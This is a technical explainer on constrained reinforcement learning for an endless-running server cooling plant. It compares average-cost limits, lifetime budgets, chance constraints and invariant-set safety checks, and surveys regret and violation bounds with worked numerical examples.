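Zhou and colleagues work with episodes and compare each policy's expected performance with the limit. A plant without episodes has no natural unit for this comparison, so the operator has to choose one. If the unit is a minute, every hot minute adds 0.99 to the positive-part violation and cool minutes subtract nothing, so the violation grows linearly even if the plant's average cost is exactly 0.01. If the unit is the whole run so far, the signed and positive-part violations are identical. A sensible unit is the period over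 which time below the limit can make up for time above it. For an electricity budget, that might be a billing period. For overheated servers there may be no such period, since running them cool next week doesn't repair them.

### What averages are good for

Limits on an average suit harm that builds up in small, similar amounts, such as mechanical wear, energy use and delays in a queue. If each hot minute takes \$2 off the value of the servers, a limit of 0.01 on the average for each run holds the long-run loss to \$10,512 a year, regardless of when the hot minutes occur. The operator can also estimate an average from the plant's ordinary logs, without returning the plant to a starting state.

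Each hot minute may not do a similar amount of damage. Ten in a row may do much more than ten scattered ones. The designer can handle this by making the cost rise with the length of the hot spell, but then the state must include how long the current spell has lasted.

The case against averages is strongest when a single event is a catastrophe. Suppose a burst pipe can flood the server hall, and each flood has a cost of 1. One flood in an endless run adds nothing to the long-run average. A flood every ten years raises it by 1/5,256,000, or about 0.00000019, which is less than 1/50,000 of the limit of 0.01.

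The owner could put a separate constraint on floods, with a limit that low. But if floods occur at random at a constant rate, the operator would need about 30 years without one to be 95% confident that the plant was meeting the limit. A Lagrange multiplier that rises only after observed floods would not protect against the first one.

### A budget for the whole run

A finite lifetime budget caps the total instead of the rate. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, require the total damage to stay within a budget $\Delta$ with probability one:

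$$\Pr\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} c_t \le \Delta\right) = 1$$

As with averages, a limit on the *expected* total would be weaker, because many cool runs could offset a disastrous one.

Budgets suit resources that run out. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, which must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. On the plant, a compressor might be rated for 1,000 emergency starts. A controller has to track how much of the budget it has used, because the right action at a given temperature and load is different with 900 starts left than with none.

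The car's journey ends at the charging station. Castellano and colleagues likewise assume that the system eventually reaches a final state under any policy, after which no more damage occurs. A continuing task has no such state. A plant with a lifetime budget of 5,256 hot minutes might use them all in its first year and would then have to stay cool forever. Over an endless run, a finite budget is therefore almost as strict as a ban on hot minutes, because the violations must eventually stop for good.

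If the operator replaces the compressor when its starts run out, each new compressor gets a new budget of starts. This requirement is much easier to meet, but it limits only the damage to each compressor, not the total over the run. The owner would need a second limit on how often the operator may replace the compressor.

### Never leaving the safe set

A joint chance constraint applies to the whole run at once. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, write it as

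$$\Pr\bigl(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t \ge 0\bigr) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$ is the safe set and $\varepsilon$ is the accepted probability of ever leaving it. They contrast it with a stagewise chance constraint, which covers only the next state. The two are easy to confuse, and the difference is enormous over a long run. If a plant has a one-in-a-million chance of overheating each minute, independently of the past, it satisfies a stagewise constraint at 99.9999%. It also has a 41% chance of overheating within a year and a 99.5% chance within ten years. Over an endless run it is certain to overheat, so whether any policy can meet the joint constraint depends on whether the danger fades fast enough.

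The joint constraint suits events that the owner never wants to happen, such as the flood. But only the first exit from the safe set counts, so once the plant has overheated, the constraint does not require the controller to cool it again. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one run in a hundred could be hot almost from the start and stay hot. The expected long-run average cost would still be at most 0.01, but those runs would fail a limit on each run's average.

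Joint chance constraints are hard to handle directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than this number, and Wachi and colleagues describe how that inequality turns a joint constraint into an ordinary cost limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for a finite run. Keeping the expected share of hot minutes below 0.01/525,600, or about 0.00000002, is enough to ensure at most a 1% chance of any hot minute in a year. The allowed share shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

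The replacement is also stricter than necessary, and Mestres and colleagues stress that the two requirements are not equivalent. If overheating always lasts an hour, each incident adds 60 to the count. Keeping the expected count below 0.01 then requires the probability of an incident to be below 0.017%, although the owner only asked for it to be below 1%.

The strictest requirement is no violation at any step:

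$$\Pr\bigl(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}\bigr) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t \ge 0$$

A no-violation requirement is the same as a lifetime budget of zero, or a joint chance constraint with $\varepsilon = 0$. Wachi and colleagues mention planetary exploration and medical treatment as applications. They also describe a version in which the threshold changes over time, like the speed limit along a road. The requirement is simple to check, since a single minute of overheating violates it, but it can be met only if some policy withstands every disturbance that could occur. On the plant, this might mean running a spare chiller all year in case server load jumps, even if it never does.

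A CMDP can have several costs, so the owner can combine requirements. A reasonable design for the plant would limit the average fraction of minutes each run spends above a warning temperature, where servers age faster. It would also set a joint chance constraint or a ban on reaching a higher temperature, at which servers fail. The table compares the options, using the plant's limit of 0.01 where a limit applies.

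| Requirement | When it suits | What it still allows on the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost below a limit | Late costs matter less, or the run may end at random | Permanent heat after 500 minutes, if $\gamma$ is 0.99 |
| Expected long-run average below a limit | Wear, energy or delay across many similar plants | Half of all plants hot 2% of the time, forever |
| Average below a limit on almost every run | Wear, energy or delay on a single plant | A hot first month, long hot spells and rare disasters |
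| Finite lifetime budget | A resource that runs out, such as rated emergency starts | The whole budget spent in one go, at any time |
| Joint chance constraint | An event that should never happen, if a small stated risk is acceptable | Unlimited heat in the runs that leave the safe set |
| No violation at any step | An intolerable event and disturbances that the controller can always withstand | No hot minutes, but possibly very high running costs |

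## Checking whether the system can stay safe forever

For many plants, no policy can satisfy a joint chance constraint over an endless run, let alone a ban on hot minutes. It is better to check for this before training, because training may not make it obvious. Cordiano and colleagues note that when no policy can meet the constraint from some starting state, the Lagrange multiplier for that state grows without limit, which a designer could mistake for slow learning.

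### A small risk every minute

Suppose that from every safe state, whatever the controller does, the plant has a probability of at least $p$ of leaving the safe set in the next minute. The probability that it stays inside for $t$ minutes is then at most

$$(1-p)^t$$

The chance of staying safe for a year is 59% at the earlier example's risk of one in a million per minute, and about 0.5% at $p = 10^{-5}$. Over an endless run, it is zero for any positive $p$. To have a 99% chance of staying safe for 20 years, the plant would need a risk of about one in a billion per minute.

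*Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) proves a more general bound that applies even when the risk isn't present at every step. If the chance of staying safe for $m$ steps is at most $\rho < 1$ from every safe state, the chance of staying safe for $n$ steps is at most $\rho^{\lfloor n/m \rfloor}$, where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, a plant that can overheat only on hot afternoons, but always has at least a 0.1% chance of overheating within the next day, has at most about a 69% chance of going a year without overheating and no chance of going forever without it.

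If the risk instead starts at $10^{-6}$ per minute and halves every year, the plant has about a 35% chance of never leaving the safe set. If the risk in year $n$ is $10^{-6}/n$ per minute, it also shrinks towards zero, but the yearly risks add up to infinity, so the plant is certain to leave eventually.

### When staying safe forever is possible

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, point out that a system in the safe set now can still violate a constraint later because its actuators are too weak to prevent it. For example, a server hall just below its temperature limit can still exceed it if the hall is heating up faster than the chillers can cool it.

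A robust invariant set leaves out such states. Once the system is inside this set, no possible disturbance can take it out. In symbols, if the next state is $f(x,d)$, where $x$ is the present state and $d$ is the disturbance, a set $S$ is robust invariant when

$$f(x,d) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every } d \in D$$

where $D$ is the set of possible disturbances.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that a safe set contains a nonempty robust invariant set if and only if the system has a positive chance of staying in the safe set forever from at least one state. The theorem has several conditions:

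- The safe set and $D$ are compact, which here means closed and bounded. The cooling plant therefore needs a lower temperature limit as well as an upper one, perhaps to prevent condensation.
- The function $f$ is continuous, so a small change in the state or the disturbance makes only a small change in the next state.
- The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution with full support on $D$. Full support means that every neighbourhood of every disturbance in $D$ has a positive probability, however small.

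The theorem has no separate control input, so it applies to a plant whose policy is already fixed. A smooth policy satisfies the continuity condition, but a thermostat that switches a chiller on at 25 degrees doesn't. If the policy picks actions at random, its randomness also counts as a disturbance. Server load and weather aren't independent from one minute to the next, so the designer has to include them in the state and treat only their unpredictable changes as disturbances.

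If there is no robust invariant set, the chance of staying safe forever is zero from every state. Raising the accepted risk $\varepsilon$ from 1% to even 99% doesn't help. So if any state has even a 1% chance, some other state has a 100% chance.

The invariant set may be much smaller than the safe set. One example in the paper has a two-dimensional state and a safe set that is a disc of radius 1. Each step multiplies the distance $r$ from the centre by $|0.5 + (0.4 + r^2)d|$, where the disturbance $d$ is between −1 and 1. In the worst case, $d = 1$ and the factor is $0.9 + r^2$, which is at most 1 only if $r^2 \le 0.1$. The largest robust invariant set therefore covers 10% of the disc. From a state outside it, a long enough series of bad disturbances would push the system out of the disc, but such a series may be very unlikely. Wu and colleagues use a sampling procedure to certify, with 99.9%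 confidence, that a system starting at distance 0.45 has at least a 94% chance of staying in the disc forever.

### Why the theorem holds

One direction is easy, because a system that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it, so its probability of staying safe forever is 1. For the other direction, let $V(x)$ be the probability of staying safe forever from state $x$, and suppose $V(x) > 0$ for some $x$. The proof then has four steps.

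1. Some safe state has the highest chance, $M$. This needs an argument because $V$ may jump from one state to the next, and a function with jumps can approach a maximum without reaching it. Continuity of $f$ ensures that $V$ at a state is never lower than the limit of its values at nearby states. On a compact set, a function with this property always reaches its maximum.
2. From a state with chance $M$, the next state also has chance $M$, with probability one. This is because $V(x)$ is the average of $V$ over the possible next states, with unsafe states counting as 0. None of these values exceeds $M$, so their average can equal $M$ only if practically all of them do.
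3. Repeating the second step shows that a system that starts among these best states stays among them forever, with probability one. They are all safe, so $M$ must be 1.
4. No disturbance at all can push the system out of the set of best states. If one could, continuity means that all sufficiently similar disturbances would push it out as well, because the set is closed. Full support gives those disturbances a positive probability, which contradicts the third step.

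Wu and colleagues credit the conclusion of the first three steps to Tkachev and Abate, and give their own proof. Tkachev and Abate state the result in terms of absorbing sets, which are sets that the system stays in with probability one once it is inside. They show that the probability of staying in a compact set forever is zero from every starting state if and only if the set has no nonempty absorbing subset. Their result requires a continuity condition but does not require the disturbances to be bounded.

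The fourth step is useful in practice because checking whether a set is robust invariant requires only the dynamics and the bounds on the disturbances, while checking whether it is absorbing requires knowing which disturbances have probability zero. But the bounds have to be right. If the designer allows for load jumps of 2 megawatts and the real ones never exceed 1, the check may fail for a plant that could run safely forever. If the designer sets the bound too low, the check may pass a plant that is certain to overheat.

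Tkachev and Abate show that a small change to the model can make even a correct "yes" wrong. Suppose that each minute, with probability $\delta$, a fault that the model leaves out puts the plant in a random state, which may be unsafe. The chance of staying safe forever is then 0, however small $\delta$ is, even if it was 1 without the faults. Over a finite period the change may hardly matter. If $\delta$ is one in a billion and every fault is unsafe, the faults lower the chance of staying safe for a year by only about 0.05 percentage points.

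### Disturbances without a bound

Cordiano and colleagues show that some systems with unbounded disturbances can stay in a bounded safe set forever, although one might expect a large enough disturbance to eventually push them out.

They start by splitting the chance of ever leaving the safe set into the chances that the first exit happens at step 0, step 1, step 2 and so on. These add up to the total, so the total can stay below $\varepsilon$ if the later chances shrink fast enough. One condition that ensures this is mean-square stability, which means that under some policy

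$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|x_t\|^2\bigr] \le c\,\rho^t\,\|x_0\|^2, \qquad 0 \le \rho < 1$$

Here $\|x_t\|$ is the distance from the target state at step $t$, and $c$ is a constant. So the expected squared distance shrinks at least as fast as a geometric series.

Now suppose that every unsafe state has a squared distance of at least $a$ from the target. Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative random quantity reaches $a$ with a probability of at most its mean divided by $a$. Applying this at each step and adding up the results gives

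$$\Pr(\text{the system ever leaves}) \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \frac{c\,\rho^t\,\|x_0\|^2}{a} = \frac{c\,\|x_0\|^2}{a(1-\rho)}$$

If the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$, the joint chance constraint holds.

For example, let $x$ be the hall's temperature minus its target, in degrees, with a safe range of ±5 degrees. Each minute the controller applies a correction meant to halve the deviation, but the valve adds a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 20% of the correction. The next deviation is then $(0.5 + 0.1w)x$, where $w$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The expected square shrinks by a factor of $0.5^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26$ per minute, so $\rho = 0.26$, $c = 1$ and $a = 25$. If the hall starts 0.4 degrees off target, the chance that it ever leaves the safe range is at most $0.16/18.5$, or about 0.9%.

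The bound can be extremely loose because Markov's inequality uses only the mean of the squared distance and does not account for how thin the Gaussian tails are. From 4 degrees off target, the bound is 86%, but the true chance is less than one in a trillion.

This argument is consistent with the equivalence theorem. If the system starts on target ($x_0 = 0$), mean-square stability requires the expected squared distance to stay at zero, so the target is an absorbing set with a single point. In the example, the valve makes no error when there is nothing to correct, so the disturbance is zero at the target. Wu and colleagues' version of the theorem doesn't cover the example, because $w$ is unbounded, but Tkachev and Abate's does.

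Cordiano and colleagues add that a similar argument works for disturbances that don't depend on the state, provided their variance decays over time. This case also fits once the state includes the current noise level. The invariant point is then the target temperature with a noise level of zero, which the system approaches as the noise decays.

By contrast, constant additive Gaussian noise gives a system in a bounded safe set at least some fixed chance of leaving at every step, so the survival arithmetic applies. In a remark, *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) gives this as an example of a system whose chance of staying safe forever is zero. According to the paper, that chance can be above zero only if the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves, and it equals the chance of eventually reaching that region without a violation.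 "Reaching" has to include getting ever closer, since the hall with the imprecise valve may never be exactly on target.

The time until an exit depends heavily on the size of the noise. Suppose the controller exactly halves the deviation every minute, and Gaussian noise is then added. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the hall should be outside the ±5 range for about one minute in 400 billion years. If the standard deviation is 1 degree, it should be outside for about eight minutes a year. The chance of staying inside forever is zero in both cases, but exits are a practical problem only with the larger noise.

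Cutting off the Gaussian tails can change the probability of staying safe forever from zero to one without noticeably changing how the system behaves over the next century. Cordiano and colleagues use bounded noise in their experiment, a Gaussian cut off at 1.5 standard deviations. For the cooling plant, bounded noise is also more realistic than noise that vanishes at the target. Servers start new jobs even when the hall is exactly on target, but they can't draw more power than the building supplies.

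### A one-dimensional example

A simple model of the hall shows how an invariant set can shrink and then disappear. Let the deviation from the target follow

$$x' = a x + u + d, \qquad |u| \le U, \quad |d| \le \bar d$$

where $x'$ is the deviation a minute later, $u$ is the controller's action, $U$ is its maximum strength and $\bar d$ is the largest disturbance. The safe set is $|x| \le L$. If $a$ is above 1, the hall is unstable and deviations grow on their own, for instance because warm servers run their fans harder and give off more heat.

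By symmetry, it is enough to look for an invariant interval from $-r$ to $r$. The hardest place to control is the edge, where $x = r$. Without any action the deviation would become $ar$. The controller can reduce this by $U$, or to zero if it is strong enough, and the worst disturbance then adds $\bar d$. The interval is robust invariant if the result is no larger than $r$:

$$\max(0,\; ar - U) + \bar d \le r$$

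For $a > 1$, this means $r$ must be at least $\bar d$ and at most $(U - \bar d)/(a - 1)$. It also can't exceed $L$, since the interval has to lie in the safe set. Such an $r$ exists only if $\bar d \le L$ and $\bar d \le U/a$.

Take $a = 1.2$, $U = 3$ and $L = 5$. The largest invariant interval then depends on the disturbance as follows.

| Largest disturbance $\bar d$ | Largest invariant interval |
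|---|---|
| 1.0 | −5 to 5 (the whole safe set) |
| 2.0 | −5 to 5 |
| 2.2 | −4 to 4 |
| 2.4 | −3 to 3 |
| 2.5 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| 2.6 | none |

The interval disappears before it can shrink to a point. It has to be at least as wide as the range of disturbances, because even if the controller brings the hall exactly to zero, the hall can be anywhere between $-\bar d$ and $\bar d$ a minute later.

At $\bar d = 2.2$, a hall 4.5 degrees above target is safe but outside the invariant interval. The controller can cool it to 2.4 degrees above target before the disturbance arrives. If every disturbance between −2.2 and 2.2 is equally likely, the hall has an 86% chance of being back in the invariant interval a minute later, and then it can stay there forever. But four worst-case disturbances in a row would take it past 5 degrees.

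A peeling procedure, which Tkachev and Abate use to define the largest absorbing subset of a set, finds the same intervals. It starts with the whole safe set and removes every state from which the system might leave in one step. It then removes every state from which the system might leave what remains, and so on. At $\bar d = 2.2$, with a controller that always cancels as much of the deviation as it can, the limit moves from 5 to 4.83, then to 4.69, and settles at 4. At $\bar d = 2.6$, it moves to 4.5, 4.08, 3.74 and so on, and after ten rounds nothing is left. Ten nearly extreme disturbances in a row, each in the harmful direction, can therefore push the hall out of the safe set from any state, whatever the controller does. Such a run has a positive probability, so the chance of staying safe forever is zero.

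If disturbances up to 2.6 are all equally likely, a run of ten such disturbances is so improbable that it would almost certainly not happen in the building's lifetime. At $\bar d = 4$, the same hall leaves the safe range after an hour or two on average, even with that controller. The check returns "no" in both cases, so a designer who gets that result should also estimate how long the plant is likely to stay in the safe range.

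Peeling is harder with many temperatures, pumps and tanks. Wu and colleagues instead search for a function $v$ that is negative everywhere outside the safe set that the system could reach in one step, and that satisfies

$$v(f(x,d)) \ge \gamma\, v(x) \quad \text{for every safe } x \text{ and every } d \in D$$

with $\gamma$ above 0 and at most 1. If $v$ is at least 0 now, it is at least 0 after the next step, so the system can't have left the safe set. The states where $v \ge 0$ therefore form a robust invariant set, provided that there are any. On nine test systems with up to six dimensions, the invariant sets covered between 6.5% and 67% of the safe set. The numerical searches took less than three seconds each, and two of the sets needed no search because the researchers could work them out by hand.

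A successful search of this kind proves that the plant can stay safe forever under the model. But the search covers only functions of a chosen form, such as polynomials of degree 6, so it may find nothing even when a suitable set exists, or find a set that could be larger. In one test system, a model of two interacting species, the first search found a set covering about 66% of the safe set, and a different method then enlarged it to about 80%.

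### What to do if the check fails

One option is to ask for safety over a finite period, such as the plant's planned life. Laurenti and Lahijanian explain a standard way to bound the chance of lasting $H$ steps. Choose a function $B$ that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Let $\eta$ be its largest value among the starting states, and let $\beta$ be a nonnegative number that bounds its expected increase in one step from any safe state. Then

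$$\Pr(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge 1 - (\eta + \beta H)$$

In one example, a random walk with Gaussian steps of standard deviation 0.1 starts within 0.25 of zero and has to stay within 1 of zero for ten steps. A polynomial of degree 4 guarantees at least an 82.75% chance of staying in that range, while the true chance is above 98%. A function that is 1 outside the safe set and 0 inside guarantees nothing, because a walk at the edge has a 50% chance of leaving in one step and the bound counts that risk once for each of the ten steps.

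For a 99% guarantee that the cooling plant stays safe for one year, $\beta$ could be at most about $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$ per minute. The guarantee has to cover the whole period the owner cares about, because renewing a 99% one-year guarantee each year could give only an 82% chance of 20 safe years.

A second option is to tolerate some violations and limit their long-run rate. The hall with Gaussian noise of 1 degree is outside its range for about eight minutes a year, far less than the 5,256 minutes that a limit of 0.01 allows. But this works only if the plant can recover. In the unstable hall with $\bar d = 2.6$, once the deviation is above 28 degrees, even the most favorable disturbance can't bring it back. Since the hall will eventually leave any bounded range, it will also go past 28 degrees, so its long-run average cost is 1 and it can't meet any lower limit. In practice the servers would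 shut down long before the deviation got that large.

Enlarging the safe set helps only some plants. A stable hall with $a = 0.8$ and $U = 3$ can hold a range of ±5 degrees against disturbances of up to 4. If they reach 4.5, widening the range to ±7.5 is enough, because the hall's natural tendency to return to its target grows with distance from it. In the unstable hall, the tendency to drift away from the target grows instead, and with $\bar d = 2.6$ no range is wide enough. Widening the range also makes sense only if the equipment can tolerate it, since an owner can change a warning threshold but not the temperature at which servers fail.

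The unstable hall needs stronger actuators or smaller disturbances, for example through a cap on how many jobs may start in the same minute. At $\bar d = 2.6$, raising $U$ from 3 to 3.12 creates an invariant interval, but only from −2.6 to 2.6, so a hall that starts 4 degrees off target could still overheat. Making the whole ±5 range invariant requires $U = 3.6$, or 20% more cooling and heating power than the original design.

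## Training under a limit on long-run average cost

Suppose the owner of the cooling plant settles for a limit on the long-run average cost, so that at most 1% of minutes may be hot. The method for finding the best policy depends on whether the designer knows the plant's transition probabilities.

### Solving the toy plant with known dynamics

The toy plant now has two modes, and the controller chooses between them every minute. In economy mode, the plant behaves as before. Boost mode cools harder but saves no money.

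| Mode | Chance that a normal minute leads to a hot one | Chance that a hot minute leads to a normal one | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.01 | 0.19 | \$1 |
| Boost | 0.002 | 0.59 | \$0 |

The linear program looks for the best occupancy table $q(s,a)$, the long-run share of time that the plant spends in each state and mode:

$$\max_{q \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,q(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,q(s,a) \le d, \quad \sum_{s,a} q(s,a) = 1,$$

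$$\sum_a q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} q(s',a')\,P(s \mid s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The last line requires the time in each state to equal the flow into it. The toy plant has only four unknown shares, so one can solve the program by hand. Hot minutes should all go to boost mode, because it ends them sooner. Let $h$ be the hot share and $x$ the share of normal minutes in economy mode. The flow from normal to hot must equal the flow back:

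$$0.01x + 0.002(1 - h - x) = 0.59h, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 74h - 0.25$$

At the limit of $h = 0.01$, this gives $x = 0.49$. The plant spends 49% of its time normal in economy mode, 50% normal in boost mode and 1% hot in boost mode. The policy therefore uses boost mode whenever the plant is hot and picks economy mode with probability 0.49/0.99, or about 49.5%, whenever it is normal. This saves \$257,544 a year, and the plant is hot for 5,256 minutes of that year. Permanent economy mode would save \$525,600 but overheat the plant for 26,280 minutes.

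The 74 in the formula is the Lagrange multiplier, so raising the limit by 0.001 would raise the average saving by \$0.074 a minute. With a charge of \$74 per hot minute, permanent boost mode scores −\$0.25 a minute. Adding back the charge for the allowed hot minutes, 74 × 0.01 = \$0.74, gives \$0.49. By strong duality, this equals the value of the constrained problem.

However, the right price is not enough to determine the right policy. Using economy mode whenever the plant is normal and boost mode whenever it is hot also scores exactly −\$0.25, but it results in 8,760 hot minutes a year, which is far too many. Permanent boost mode results in about 1,776 but saves nothing. A controller that only maximises the priced reward could learn either policy.

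### Why the linear program can return a useless policy

In a unichain system, every table that satisfies the flow equations belongs to some stationary policy, but this is not always true in a weakly communicating system. Yu, Baek and Lee give an example that supplies numbers for the earlier case of two chillers, where no stationary policy is optimal. The controller earns a reward of 1 for each minute it stays on the cheap chiller, one cooling credit for each minute it stays on the cool chiller, and neither for a minute spent switching. The limit requires the plant to earn credits in at least half of all minutes.

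The best table assigns half the time to staying on each chiller and none to switching, for an average reward of 0.5. It satisfies the flow equations, since nothing flows between the chillers. But the policy read off the table never switches, so if the plant starts on the cool chiller, it stays there and earns no reward.

The set of attainable tables isn't convex, which means that a point halfway between two members can lie outside the set. One stationary policy keeps the plant on the cool chiller, and another moves it to the cheap one and leaves it there. No stationary policy attains the table halfway between theirs, but random switching comes close. If the controller leaves the cool chiller with probability $\varepsilon$ each minute and the cheap one with probability $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, it meets the limit exactly and earns

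$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the plant switches about every 100 minutes and earns 0.490. At 0.001 it earns 0.499.

Primal-dual methods need strong duality, which is usually proved with the linear program. Yu, Baek and Lee proved in May 2026 that strong duality still holds, because the attainable set lacks only some boundary points of the polytope, the flat-sided region that the flow equations define.

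1. All tables in the interior of the polytope are attainable. An interior table gives every action some time in every state the plant keeps returning to, so its policy keeps the plant moving through all of them. Interior tables come arbitrarily close to the best table in the polytope, so the linear program has the right value even when its policy is useless.
2. The program over the whole polytope is an ordinary linear program, so it has strong duality. Its value equals that of the priced problem at the best price.
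3. Once the price is fixed, some corner of the polytope is optimal, and all corners are attainable. A corner describes a plant that circulates within one region and takes the same action every time it visits a state. The controller can steer the plant into that region first, and the trip doesn't affect the long-run shares. The priced problem therefore has the same value over policies as over the polytope.

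In the two-chiller example, the best price is 1 per credit. At that price, staying on either chiller scores 0.5 a minute, the same value that the random policies approach.

The theorem applies to weakly communicating systems with finitely many states and actions, as long as some policy meets the limit. A plant whose compressor can burn out permanently isn't weakly communicating, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Yu, Baek and Lee say it is unclear whether strong duality holds over stationary policies for such systems.

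### Learning the dynamics in one run

A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate them while it runs the plant. Theorists measure the price of learning with two totals. Regret is the reward lost during learning relative to the best policy that meets the constraint. The other total is the signed cumulative violation:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (J^* - r_t), \qquad \text{Violation}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (c_t - d)$$

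Here $J^*$ is the best average reward under the limit and $T$ is the number of steps so far.

Many algorithms count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and keep a confidence set of the models that the counts don't rule out. They then plan as if the most favourable model in the set were true. This approach, called optimism, makes the learner try actions it knows little about. If an action turns out badly, the counts correct the estimate. Optimism has a drawback when there is a safety limit, because the learner assumes that an untried fan speed will keep the plant cool until the data show otherwise.

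*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, by Chen, Jain and Luo, uses a confidence set in which an estimate $\hat p$ from $n$ trials may be off by up to

$$4\sqrt{\hat p\,\alpha} + 28\alpha, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln(2SAT/\delta)}{n}$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions and a small failure probability $\delta$. Take the toy plant with a one-year run and $\delta = 0.01$. After 100,000 normal minutes in economy mode, or 69 days, the learner might estimate the chance of overheating at 0.01. The margin is then 0.011, so the learner can still plan as if economy mode never overheats a normal plant.

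The learner also has to plan over an endless future. One solution, called finite-horizon approximation, is to plan in blocks of $H$ steps without resetting the plant between them. Chen, Jain and Luo bound the loss from planning only to the end of each block. If a stationary policy has the same average reward $J$ from every state, its expected total reward over $H$ steps differs from $HJ$ by at most the span of its bias function. The bias of a state is the total extra reward, relative to the average, that comes from starting there, and the span is the gap between the highest and lowest bias. The same bound holds for costs. In permanent economy mode, for example, a hot start adds five hot minutes in total compared with a normal start, whether the block lasts a day or a year.

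There are $T/H$ cuts, so their total loss shrinks as blocks get longer. But longer blocks also give errors in the estimated model more time to build up, and the bound on those errors grows like $\sqrt{HT}$. The two terms balance at $H = T^{1/3}$, where both equal $T^{2/3}$. For one year of plant operation, the blocks would be about 81 minutes long.

The approximation also loosens the limit. Chen, Jain and Luo add the span of the best policy's cost bias to each block's allowance, so that this policy stays eligible from any starting state. Their formula for the block length, which also accounts for the number of states and actions, gives 41 minutes for a one-year run of the toy plant. A 1% limit would allow 0.41 hot minutes per block, and adding the span raises this to 2.09. Permanent economy mode has an expected 1.8 hot minutes in a block that starts normal, so the planner may choose it for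 all such blocks, even though its long-run average is five times the limit. The theorem is still correct, because it bounds the violation only up to a constant factor, but a year is too short for the bound to help this plant.

### Room to spare

Most of these algorithms also need the Slater condition, which requires some policy to have an average cost strictly below the limit. In the toy plant, staying in boost mode permanently has an average cost of about 0.0034, which is 0.0066 below the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal Lagrange multiplier is at most one divided by this slack, which gives a bound of 151 here, and its true value is 74.

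The condition keeps a learner from raising the penalty weight on cost indefinitely after a period of high cost. Yu, Baek and Lee cap the weight at twice the bound that the condition implies. The designer has to know how far below the cost limit a policy can stay, but not which policy does so. If this slack is tiny, the cap is very large and the guarantees become weak.

Chen, Jain and Luo's algorithm for ergodic systems uses the slack differently. It aims slightly below the real limit, so that later costs below the limit offset early violations. It runs each policy for a whole block but excludes the first part of the block when measuring the policy's average cost, because the state left by the previous policy can still affect costs there. The signed violation then stays below a constant, however long the run lasts.

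The constant depends on the mixing time, the hitting time (the inverse of the smallest long-run share that any policy gives any state) and the slack, and it can be enormous. For the toy plant, these are about 10 minutes, 296 and 0.0066. One term of the bound is then about $10^{17}$ hot minutes, or more than 200 billion years, before including numerical constants and logarithms. The real violation may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove that for any run an operator will see.

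### What the bounds allow in a year

Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2023) studied the same problem in *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, using optimistic estimates in finite systems. In *Achieving Sub-Linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP with Linear Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2023) studied systems with too many states to count visits to each. They assumed that the transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action, so experience in one state carries over to others.

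In September 2026, Yu, Bae and Lee compared fifteen results of this kind, and the table shows eight of them. The bounds omit logarithms and all factors that depend on the system, and the last column gives their values at $T = 525{,}600$. "Efficient" means that the computing time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

| Result | Main assumptions | Regret | Violation | Efficient? | Violation in a year |
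|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Unichain, fast mixing | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | Yes | 6,500 |
| Chen, Jain and Luo, policy optimisation | Ergodic, known mixing and hitting times | $\sqrt T$ | Constant | Yes | Doesn't grow with $T$ |
| Chen, Jain and Luo, blocks | Weakly communicating | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | Yes | 6,500 |
| Chen, Jain and Luo, blocks with span limits | Weakly communicating | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | No | 725 |
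| Ghosh and colleagues, primal-dual | Weakly communicating, linear | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | Yes | 19,500 |
| Ghosh and colleagues, inefficient version | Weakly communicating, linear, restricted policy class | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | No | 725 |
| Yu, Baek and Lee, May 2026 | Weakly communicating, linear | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | Yes | 6,500 |
| Yu, Bae and Lee, September 2026 | Weakly communicating, finite | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | Yes | 725 |

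Singh and colleagues' bounds hold on average over runs, and the others hold with high probability. Chen, Jain and Luo describe Singh and colleagues' setting as ergodic, while Yu, Bae and Lee call it unichain with extra conditions.

The plant is ordinarily allowed 5,256 hot minutes a year. A violation of 725 minutes brings the total to 14% above that allowance, a violation of 6,500 to more than twice the allowance, and a violation of 19,500 to almost five times. These figures are useful only for comparing growth rates, because they leave out factors that can be large, such as the constant for the ergodic case.

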